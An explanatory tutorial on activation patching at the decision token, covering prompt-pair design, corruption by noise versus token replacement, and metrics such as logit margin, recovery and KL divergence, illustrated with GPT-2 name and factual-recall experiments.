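# Using activation patching at the decision token to find where a language model's choice is settled

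## What activation patching is and what the decision token does

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network determine its output. A researcher runs the network on one input, records the values it computes, and copies some of them into a run on a different input. If the output changes, those values carry information that affects it. The method is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. It suits cases where a language model chooses between a few options, such as two names, the letters A to D, or refusing and complying.

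The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", since John is the giver. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on 100,000 sentences of this kind. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%, because many other words could also follow "to". A patching experiment ignores those other words and measures only the model's choice between "Mary" and "John".

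### From the prompt to the answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own position. Different models split text differently. In *PatchLens*, a browser tool that introduces beginners to these methods, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues avoided this complication by using only single-token names. The last token of the prompt, here "to", is the decision token, and the model's output at its position determines which token comes next. "Mary" and "John" are the answer tokens.

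At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it, so that at any depth it is, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the sum of the original encoding and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer makes two kinds of addition. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already at a position and has no access to any other. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. In symbols:

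h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads, and m(i, l) is the contribution of its MLP. The attention term depends only on the states at positions 1 to i, and the MLP term depends only on the state at position i.

Attention is therefore the only way one word can affect what the model computes at another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At the word "to", it would have no information about Mary, John or the store, so its prediction would be the same for every sentence that ends in "to".

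After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a large matrix, a step called unembedding. This produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but only the output at the decision token determines the next token. For a longer reply, the model appends the new token to the prompt and runs again. Researchers measure a choice between two answers by the margin, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. In the experiment on names, the margin averaged 3.56 in favour of the correct name. A margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

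### Why the choice passes through the decision token

The logits that decide between "Mary" and "John" depend on a single vector, the residual stream at "to" after the last layer. Information the model computes at other positions affects the answer only if attention moves it into that vector. For any model and any question, replacing this vector with the one from a run on another prompt produces exactly the other prompt's output. A large effect at the decision token in the last layers therefore follows from the architecture and gives no information about how the model arrived at its answer.

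Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found this contrast in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of GPT-2 small, a thousand factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They added random noise to the encoding of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one original state at a time. Restoring states at the last token of the prompt in the late layers had a strong effect, which they called "unsurprising". They also discovered a second site many layers earlier, at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the lost points. MLPs contributed most of the effect at this early site, while attention mattered more at the end of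 the prompt. They hypothesized that the model looks up the fact while it processes the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the decision token at the end of the prompt.

After the last attention layer, a change to the state at "Mary" or "John" can no longer affect the answer, because nothing after that layer moves information between positions. In some recent models, other positions stop mattering much earlier. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes patching experiments on three small models that could ask for help but would lose score by doing so. One of them, Gemma-4-E4B-it, has 42 layers, and the last 18 reuse the keys and values of lower layers (the vectors through which attention heads read other positions). From layer 23 onward, only the state at the last position affects later computation. The same experiments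 patch the decision token itself, but only within the first 90% of the model's depth. This excludes the final layers, where swapping the state would carry the output over almost by construction.

### The procedure in three runs

An experiment on the Mary and John sentence needs a second prompt that is nearly the same but calls for the other answer. One such prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes one word and makes "John" the right continuation. By convention, the original is called the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt, even though the altered sentence here is grammatical.

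The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted prompt, recording its internal states each time. In a third run, the model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites its state at a chosen layer and position with the state recorded at the same place in the other prompt's run. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) formally defines patching as computing the model's states in the usual order, but replacing the computed value with the supplied one at each patched location and continuing from there. The patch can change only the states downstream of it.

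Suppose the margin in favour of "Mary" is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a clean state into the corrupted run raises the margin to +3, that state is enough to produce the whole difference in margin between the prompts. If the margin stays at −3, the patch made no difference to the choice. Most patches give a margin between these two values.

Researchers can copy states in either direction. In denoising, they copy clean states into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the clean answer. In noising, they copy corrupted states into the clean run to find which ones disrupt that answer.

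The differences between the prompts determine what the experiment can find. Both versions of the sentence are identical up to the comma after "store". Each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so the internal states up to that comma are also identical, and swapping them does nothing. The model surely uses those states, since they hold the names, but this pair of prompts cannot show it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this selectivity as the method's main advantage. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", one can take states from "The Louvre is in" to trace the landmark, or from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to trace the language of the prompt.

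The method came to language models from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect flows through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed the prompt "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". They then ran the model on the original prompt, gave one neuron or attention head the value it had on the changed prompt, and measured how the balance between "he" and "she" shifted. In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) defined the "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. It swaps internal vectors between two inputs to test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. Meng and colleagues' experiment on facts added the name "causal tracing". Papers still use all of these names, often for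 the same operation.

### Reading a state, removing it and swapping it

Researchers often use three other techniques alongside patching. Ablation removes a component's information by setting its output to zero, to an average or to a value from another prompt. This shows whether the behaviour depends on that component for any reason. The logit lens applies the unembedding step to an intermediate state as if it were the final one, which shows which tokens that state already favours. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some variable from internal states. It can show that information is present even in a form that favours no particular token.

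Of these, only ablation interferes with the model. The logit lens, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits to a 2020 text by the writer nostalgebraist, takes little compute and gives vivid results, but a state's top-ranked token can be a poor guide to how the state will affect the model's output. Lincroft and colleagues took the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, at layer 20, where the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. They then patched that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, which the model would have completed with "Rome". The model answered "Paris" rather than the lens's top-ranked token, "France".

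Probes can find information in many more places than the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model (a transformer that reads a whole text at once and has no decision token of the kind discussed here) trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". Their probes could recover the relation between the two words from 34 of the 36 internal locations they examined. They then picked the most promising location and swapped its vectors between all pairs of examples, about seven million swaps. The largest group they found in which the swaps had the effects their algorithm predicted contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. Part of the shortfall may be due to the search, which, as they acknowledge, covered only one location exhaustively and used a rough method to find groups. Still, the probes alone would have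 suggested that the model could be using the relation almost anywhere.

### Three meanings of "settled"

The place where a model's choice is settled can mean where the deciding information first exists, where that information reaches the decision token, or where it becomes a preference for one answer token over the other. These may be three separate places in a given model, so an experiment that finds one does not establish where the other two are.

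In the sentence about Mary and John, the answer depends on "John" occurring twice. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that detect the repetition at the second "John", several tokens before the end. Other heads, in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), carry this signal to the decision token, mostly as a pointer to the position of the repeated name. The signal steers heads in layers 9 and 10 away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and write that name into the output. Between these two steps, the decision token already holds the information needed to settle the choice, but the logit lens may not yet show it favouring "Mary".

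Patching the residual stream at the decision token, one layer at a time, shows at which layer the deciding information arrives there. *For What Reason?* (2026) did this with a LLaMA model that had to choose between "able" and "unable" after sentences joined by "so" or "yet". Swapping the state at the final token had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the decision from around layer 15. Patching the attention layers at "so" or "yet" had its effect in the early to middle layers. This is consistent with the model processing the connective at its own position and later moving the result to the final token. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for viewing and editing the residual stream, calls this kind of transfer a "handoff". The flip alone does not show whether the state at layer 15 already favours "able" or holds a signal that later layers still have to turn into a word.

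Finding where the information first exists requires patching earlier positions, where the architecture also guarantees one result. If two prompts differ in a single token, replacing that token's encoding before the first layer turns one prompt into the other, and the answer changes with it. A patch therefore has its full effect at the changed token before the first layer and at the decision token after the last layer, whatever the model does in between. The experiment is informative about the path between these two points: the layers at which the changed token loses its influence, the positions that take over that influence, and the depth at which the decision token acquires it.

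## Choosing the decision token and building the prompt pair

The two prompts affect what a patching experiment can find, so researchers design and test them before patching. They phrase each prompt so that the next token is the answer, then check that the model answers both as intended and that the prompts differ in only one respect.

### Making the next token the answer

A chat model asked to name the colour of corn may begin with "The" or "Corn", and its output at that position then carries little information about the colour. Researchers avoid this by writing the start of the answer into the prompt. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) ends its multiple-choice prompts with "The correct answer is:". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) ends them with "Answer: (", after which a letter is almost the only natural continuation. *Training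 Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes another constraint, in which both prompts of a pair list the same permitted answers and ask for one of them "and nothing else". Such formats may also change the behaviour under study, especially refusal, since a model that has to answer with a letter has little room to decline.

Next, the researcher checks which token stands for each answer. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35, but "D" with a space before it is token 423. Some multiple-choice tests put the space at the end of the prompt, while others make it part of the answer token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on fifteen models and found higher accuracy when the space was part of the answer token. The difference was over 11% for one large model on one dataset. A researcher who ends the prompt at "Answer:" and then reads the logit of the letter without a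 space may be measuring a token that the model was unlikely to produce.

Names and numbers need the same check. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, put each name into the sentence "I am {name}" to verify that it was a single token in every model they tested. The benchmark's Llama and GPT-2 models encode the sum 91 as one token, but its Qwen and Gemma models split it into digits, so their output at the decision token determines only the first digit, 9.

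Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, which usually ends with a marker that opens the model's reply. The decision token is then the last token of that marker, after the end of the question. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* warns that templates already include special tokens, which a later tokenization step can add again. One extra token at the start shifts every index by one, and if it appears in only one of the two prompts, every patch copies a state to the wrong token. Padding can cause a similar error when prompts of unequal length run together, because the last index may then point to filler. Printing both prompts token by token, with their indices, reveals these errors.

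### Checking the answers to both prompts

Before patching, Wiegreffe and colleagues require that the model answer both prompts correctly and that the two answers differ. If the model gets the corrupted prompt wrong, its states in that run do not represent the answer the researcher assumes. In a study of refusal or of a known error, the model must instead behave as the researcher intends on each prompt, whether or not its answer is right.

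Accuracy needs to be checked on both prompts in a pair, because a model that answers the original correctly may fail on the altered version. Mueller and colleagues tested models on four-option questions about colours and on altered versions of them. Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered every original correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 52% when random letters such as E, Z, F and L replaced A to D. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92% on the originals, which state a colour and then ask for it, such as "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?" It scored 70% when the noun changed, as in "A banana is pink", and 96% when the colour changed to match ("A banana is yellow"). This suggests that the model's learned association between bananas and yellow interfered with copying the colour from the prompt. A researcher who patched between the salmon and pink-banana versions without checking accuracy would include many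 pairs in which one run gave the wrong answer.

A looser filter compares only the two answers. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which examines how models close brackets, describes generating many candidate corrupted prompts and keeping those on which the clean prompt's answer had a lower logit than the corrupted prompt's answer. The corrupted margin therefore favours the corrupted prompt's answer, but a third token may still be the model's first choice.

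### Changing one thing and keeping the length

A patch normally copies a state to the same position in the other run, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023) assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths and different answers for *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. They made the second prompt by replacing "45" with "01" and used only years that the tokenizer split into two pairs of digits.

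Even with equal lengths, a patch cannot detect anything that the two prompts have in common, and a short formula gives the reason. Suppose a component has the value v in the run that receives the patch and v′ in the other run. With M for the margin, the effect of the patch is

effect = M(run with v′) − M(run with v)

Patching a component has no effect when its value is the same in both runs (v′ = v), however much the model relies on it. For example, in Heimersheim and Nanda's pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", any component that establishes that the answer should be a country does the same thing in both runs, so patching does not detect it. To find what determines which attribute of a landmark the model recalls, they suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

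### What each change of names traces

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The table below follows their list and adds one pair from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which the names swap positions but the answer stays the same.

| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What patching against the clean prompt can trace |
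|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (clean) | Mary, named second | |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob, named second | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | The recipient's name and its position together |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | The recipient's name, with its position fixed |
| Mary and John … John | Mary, named first | The recipient's position, with the name fixed |
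| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the components involved |

The example in the fourth row changes both the order of the names and who gives and who receives, although Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as changing only the order. The fifth row does change only the order, which breaks the rule that the two answers should differ. That pair can still show that a state holds a position rather than a name. Suppose a state encodes "the repeated name came second". In the clean sentence, the second name is "Mary", so copying that state into the clean run would steer the model away from "Mary" and towards "John", an answer that neither prompt calls for. The usual recovery score does not work for this pair because there is no gap between the two margins to close.

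Zhang and Nanda showed that which attention heads patching detects in GPT-2 small depends heavily on how the prompt is changed. They averaged over 500 sentences and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed which name was repeated, patching detected three of the four heads in layers 7 and 8 that carry the signal about the repeated name, but only one of the three main heads that write the answer. They then replaced the first two names with unrelated ones and left the third alone, as in "Alice and Bob … John". With effects measured by the margin, patching now detected all three writing heads and none of the four signalling heads.

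The direction of patching probably explains part of this. They copied clean states into the corrupted run, where "Mary" no longer appeared in the prompt. Restoring a head that only signals which name to avoid cannot supply the missing name. Both pairs were needed to reveal the route from the repeated name to the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens wherever the task allows it.

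### Moving an option or changing its letter

The correct option in a multiple-choice question has content, a position in the list and a letter. Some of Mueller and colleagues' changes to the salmon question separate these three more fully than others.

| Change | Options | Answer | What differs for the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink | D | |
| Move the content | A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C | Place and letter |
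| Replace the letters | E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L | Letter |
| Do both | E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white | F | Place and letter |
| Change the colour throughout | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. yellow | D | Content |

Moving an answer's content to another option changes both its position and its letter, because the letters stay in order down the list. An effect found with this pair could therefore come from a state that represents "third option" or one that represents "C". Replacing the letters instead keeps the position fixed. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, in one model, patching with the two kinds of pair identified different layers.

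Wong and colleagues used a cleaner version of the second change. They kept the same four letters but swapped the correct option's letter with another, so "white" might stay first in the list but be labeled B. They patched states at the line break after each option, where "the same position" can have two meanings. When an option has moved, its clean state can be patched into the line that now has the same content or the line that has the same letter. The first patch tests whether the information belongs to the content, and the second tests whether it belongs to the letter. Both are legitimate, so researchers have to report which one they used.

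### From added noise to replaced tokens

Building matched pairs takes work. Meng and colleagues avoided it by corrupting the subject with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was three times that of the token encodings. This method doesn't need a second landmark of the right length, but it produces no definite wrong answer, which makes the margin awkward to define.

Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the prompt with noise to symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length, such as one landmark for another. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as expected from Meng and colleagues' account, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement. Over several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

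Replacement sometimes gave sharper results than noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, its peaks were up to four times as strong, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. On the task about years, the methods identified mostly different attention heads. Four of the heads found by replacement matched the findings of earlier studies that used more elaborate techniques, while the results under noise were scattered.

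Their explanation is that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. They examined the attention heads that write the answer in the two-name task. On clean sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles reversed, but under noise the attention split into 0.26 for one name and 0.21 for the other. They then restored the heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the writing heads. This recovered the whole margin under replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half under noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged other inputs to the writing heads as well as removing the information about which name was repeated.

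Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not claim that results obtained with noise were illusory. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and they copied states only from clean to corrupted runs. They recommended replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no analogous tokens exist or the prompts cannot be made the same length.

Later work has largely followed that advice. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that noise had seen little recent use, partly because the model can still give the right answer if there is slightly too little of it. Mueller and colleagues used changed prompts for all the evaluations in their benchmark, partly because a patched component then takes only values that the model computes for some input. They also fixed which changed prompt goes with which original, so that different methods are tested on the same pairs. *Findings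 of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report of a competition that used the benchmark, describes the same fixed pairing. Lincroft and colleagues teach beginners with minimally different prompts and no noise.

The choice of corruption does not always change the conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four corruption strategies in models that process protein sequences. The choice of strategy affected how many components were needed to reproduce the behaviour more than it affected the underlying mechanism. Still, a result is safer if it holds under two kinds of corruption than if it depends on only one.

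### Rotating answers and labels

A model may favour one letter regardless of the question. If the correct answer is always A, a model with a strong preference for A will answer correctly even if it can't solve the questions. This preference can also distort patching results. If a patch merely disrupts the model, which then defaults to A, the patch will appear to restore the correct answer in every pair whose clean answer is A. When the clean answers are spread evenly over the four letters, this happens in only a quarter of the pairs, and breaking the results down by letter shows that the apparent successes are all pairs whose clean answer is A.

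Wiegreffe and colleagues made four versions of each question, placing the correct option in a different position each time. They repeated this with the labels Q, Z, R and X and with the numbers 1 to 4, which gave twelve prompts per question. A model that always chose the same label would score 25% on each set of four. They judged each model by its worst score across the three sets of labels. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the models they went on to study, showed a preference for A at layer 20 but little preference among the letters from layer 22 onward. Someone who looked only at questions with the answer A could have mistaken layer 20 for the place where the choice forms.

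Rotating the options still leaves each letter tied to one position in the list, since A always comes first. Wong and colleagues separated letter from position by randomly reassigning the letters while keeping the options in order. Similarly, in the two-name task, each name needs to be the answer equally often, and the answer needs to come first as often as second. It also helps to run each pair in both directions, as Zhang and Nanda did with their factual prompts, using each prompt once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one.

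### Faults to look for in a prompt pair

A patch before the first changed token should have no effect beyond rounding error. If a plot shows effects there, the positions are probably misaligned because the prompts differ in token count or template markers. As another check, a researcher can patch a run with its own states, which should leave the output unchanged.

A prompt pair that changes two variables at once is harder to notice, because it often gives strong, tidy results. In their colour questions, Mueller and colleagues moved the correct answer by swapping two options. In their school science example, all four options changed places, so a patch at any option's line carries a change of content as well as information about which option is correct. You can usually catch this by writing out both prompts and listing every property that differs, as in the tables above.

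Some corrupted prompts have no clear answer. After "John and Mary … Alice", either of the first two names would fit. The pair with "1745" and "1701" has a milder version of this problem, since almost any two digits give a later year than 1701. Such prompts are suitable for removing information, as Wang and colleagues did with sentences containing three unrelated names in their ablations. The prompts are less suitable for testing whether a state carries one answer rather than another, because the corrupted run has no single competing answer.

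Keeping only prompt pairs that the model answers correctly can bias the sample towards easy items. In their arithmetic test, Zhang and Nanda drew 200 prompts and discarded those that GPT-J got wrong, so their results describe how the model behaves when it succeeds. The mechanism may also vary among the prompts that the model answers correctly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes finding a separate set of important components in GPT-2 for each of two sentences that required a singular or plural verb. One began "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the other "The teachers the parent". On the second sentence, the components found on that sentence shifted the difference in probability by 0.07 in the intended direction, while those found on the first shifted it by 0.22 in the opposite direction.

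Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a narrow set of prompts to explore and a wide set to confirm a hypothesis. A narrow set makes it easier to tell what each component tracks, but the finding applies only to prompts of that kind. Careful researchers therefore report how many items the filter removed and repeat the main test on other templates and on harder questions that the model still answers correctly.

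## Measuring how far a patch moves the choice

A patch usually shifts the scores of both answers and rarely switches the model fully from one to the other. To compare patches across hundreds of layers and positions, researchers need one number for each patch. They usually take the margin between the two scores and rescale it by the difference in margin between the two unpatched runs.

### Margin and recovery

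Let a be the clean prompt's answer and b the corrupted prompt's answer. The margin is

m = logit(a) − logit(b)

The softmax function divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total. That total cancels in a comparison of two tokens, so e^m is the ratio of their probabilities. If a and b were the only possible answers, the probability of a would be 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Recovery expresses the patched margin as a position between the two unpatched runs:

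R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose the clean margin is +3 and the corrupted margin is −3. A patched margin of −3 gives R = 0 (no effect), and a patched margin of +3 gives R = 1 (the full effect of changing the prompt). If the patched margin is −4, R is about −0.17, because the patch moved the model further towards the corrupted prompt's answer. If it is +4, R is about 1.17, because the margin for the clean answer is larger than it was on the clean prompt. R can exceed 1 because some components lower the margin for the right answer, and a patch may restore the states that raise it without restoring those that lower it.

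The same formula works for noising, but in that case R starts at 1 and falls as the patch disrupts the clean answer. Some papers plot 1 − R instead.

Metrics with similar names can use different formulas. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, divide the margin after an intervention by the clean margin, without using the corrupted margin. A margin of zero scores 0% on their scale but R = 0.5 in the example above. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, base their "recovery score" on how quickly the output departs from the clean result as more components receive corrupted values.

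### Margins for four options

With four options, a researcher can measure the target's margin as its logit minus either the strongest rival's logit or the mean logit of all three rivals. The margin against the mean can be positive even when the model prefers a rival. If the target A has a logit of 5 and B, C and D have 6, 0 and 0, the model answers B, and the margin against the strongest rival is −1. The rivals' mean is 2, so the margin against the mean is +3. A patch that lowers C and D by 3 each raises the margin against the mean to +5 but leaves the margin against the strongest rival at −1.

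Comparing against the strongest rival therefore better predicts which letter the model will produce. But the strongest rival may change from run to run, and R then mixes comparisons between different pairs of letters. Fixing the rival in advance, usually as the corrupted prompt's answer, avoids this. Using the mean also avoids switching rivals, but it gives weight to options the model was never likely to choose.

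*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) combines two measures. The first compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options, since a component can support an answer by lowering the logits of the others. The second records whether the correct answer's logit becomes the highest of the four.

Sometimes each side of the choice is a set of tokens, as when many different first words can indicate refusal or compliance. The logit of a set is log Σ e^logit, summed over its tokens. The difference between the two sets' logits is the log of the ratio of their total probabilities.

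### Why the margin suits transformers

The final residual stream is a sum of what the components have written, and unembedding takes a weighted sum of its entries for each token. If w(a) and w(b) are the weights for the two answers and σ is the scale by which the final normalisation divides, a component that writes the vector c adds

(w(a) − w(b)) · c / σ

to the margin. (Any fixed rescaling in the normalisation is folded into the weights.) Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the sentence about Mary and John, it adds 1 to the margin in favour of "Mary", however strongly the model already prefers either name.

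How much a given change in the logit margin affects probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to a margin of zero raises the two-way probability of "Mary" from 0.50 to 0.88. If that probability is already 0.98, adding 2 to the margin raises it only to about 0.997. A researcher who ranked components by change in probability would score one contribution at 38 percentage points and an identical one at less than 2.

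σ breaks this additivity because it depends on the whole residual stream, so removing one component slightly rescales all the others. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with σ held fixed, then computed the exact effect by removing the head's output and normalising again. On ordinary text, the average error was 49% of the average effect. After they fine-tuned the model to work without normalisation, the error was zero.

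That error concerns single logits and may be smaller for margins. Holding σ fixed gives everything else in the residual stream the wrong scale, so the error grows with the logit or margin that the other components produce. It would therefore affect a margin of 3 or 4 less than a large raw logit. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of the task about years, found that readings without the normalisation differed from normalised direct effects only in magnitude.

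None of this makes R inaccurate for a given patch, because the patched model runs its normalisation as usual. The problem arises when someone divides a margin into shares for individual heads. Recoveries from separate patches also may not sum to 1, because a patch also changes what later components compute.

### The baseline in GPT-2 small

The margin and the probability can diverge widely, as they do in Wang and colleagues' results for the two-name task. The odds there are 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, which gives it a probability of 97% if only the two names are counted, but its mean probability over the whole vocabulary is 49%. On a sentence with exactly these values, the wrong name would get about 1.4% and other words would share the roughly half that remains.

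Wang and colleagues also tested prompts in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", repeated one of the names before the gift.

| Sentences | Mean margin | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Giver mentioned once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Recipient mentioned once more | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

An extra mention of the giver barely changed the margin, but it raised the right name's probability by ten percentage points. Most of that gain must have come from words other than the two names. An extra mention of the recipient cut the margin by about two thirds and left the wrong name more probable than the right one in almost a quarter of the sentences.

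The way a study scores success matters just as much. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names to get their 99.3%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found only 79.7% on 300 prompts of the same kind. They let the model write its most probable continuation and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. They describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two percentages measure different things.

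The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object changing hands was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not report which words it wrote instead. It may have written the wrong name, or it may have continued with a word like "the", as in "gave the keys to the guard", in which case the margin could still have favoured the right name on every one of those prompts. With four other random seeds for generating the prompts, overall accuracy reached 85.7%, but the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%.

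### What other metrics detect and miss

A small example shows why researchers compute several metrics. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the", where "the" represents every continuation that is not a name. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the clean run's distribution, q is the distribution in the run being compared, and the sum is over all tokens. The last three rows of the table show the corrupted run with its logits changed.

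| Run | Logits of Mary, John, the | Margin | R | Probability of Mary | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 0, 3 | +3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0, 3, 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| Mary raised by 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| John lowered by 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Both names raised by 3 | 3, 6, 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.05 | 2.23 |

The margin changes by the same amount whether the patch promotes "Mary" or suppresses "John", and it correctly does not change when the patch raises both names equally. The probability of "Mary" does not distinguish suppressing "John" from raising both names, although only suppressing "John" affects the choice between them.

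The raw logit of "Mary" is 3 whether the patch raises only that name's logit or the logits of both names. Raw logits also have an arbitrary zero point, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the output probabilities unchanged. They can still be useful when the researcher subtracts the mean logit over the vocabulary, which removes any shift common to all tokens.

Log-probability measures relative changes, so it registers a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 that would hardly show on a probability plot. Like probability, it cannot separate the model's choice between names from its tendency to produce a name at all. It also levels off once the model strongly favours the right answer, even if the margin continues to grow.

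Rank and flip rate (the share of prompt pairs on which the patch changes the preferred answer) change only when a patch pushes an answer past a threshold. If five heads each add a fifth of the needed margin, none of them flips the answer alone. If we patched them one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place, the last head would seem to cause the whole flip. These measures are better for confirming a result than for searching, because they show whether the model now gives the other answer.

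The choice of metric can change the layer at which a choice appears to settle. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15. The answer's probability jumped around layer 17 and levelled off after layer 18, though the margin rose only modestly around layer 17. Someone who saw only the rank or only the probability would report a sharp transition, but the layer they reported would depend on which metric they saw.

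KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so it rises when a patch moves the output away from the clean run in either direction. It also rises with changes that have nothing to do with the choice, and it gives little weight to improbable tokens. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee small differences in log-probability. For example, if the wrong name's probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 and all other tokens shrink in proportion, the margin falls by about 0.69 but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

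### Probability and margin on the same patches

Zhang and Nanda compared probability and the margin as metrics for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. After patching five neighbouring MLP layers together at the subject's last token, they did the same at every position and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by replacing the subject, this ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the margin. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with the margin.

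These ratios compare positions within a single plot, so they do not show that measuring by probability gives effects several times as large. They do affect the conclusion about where the model recalls the fact. The last subject token has by far the largest effect when measured by probability, as Meng and colleagues' account would predict. When effects are measured by the margin instead, that token leads only slightly under replacement, and the middle tokens contribute more under noise. The exponential relation between logits and probability may explain part of this difference, since it exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks the rest.

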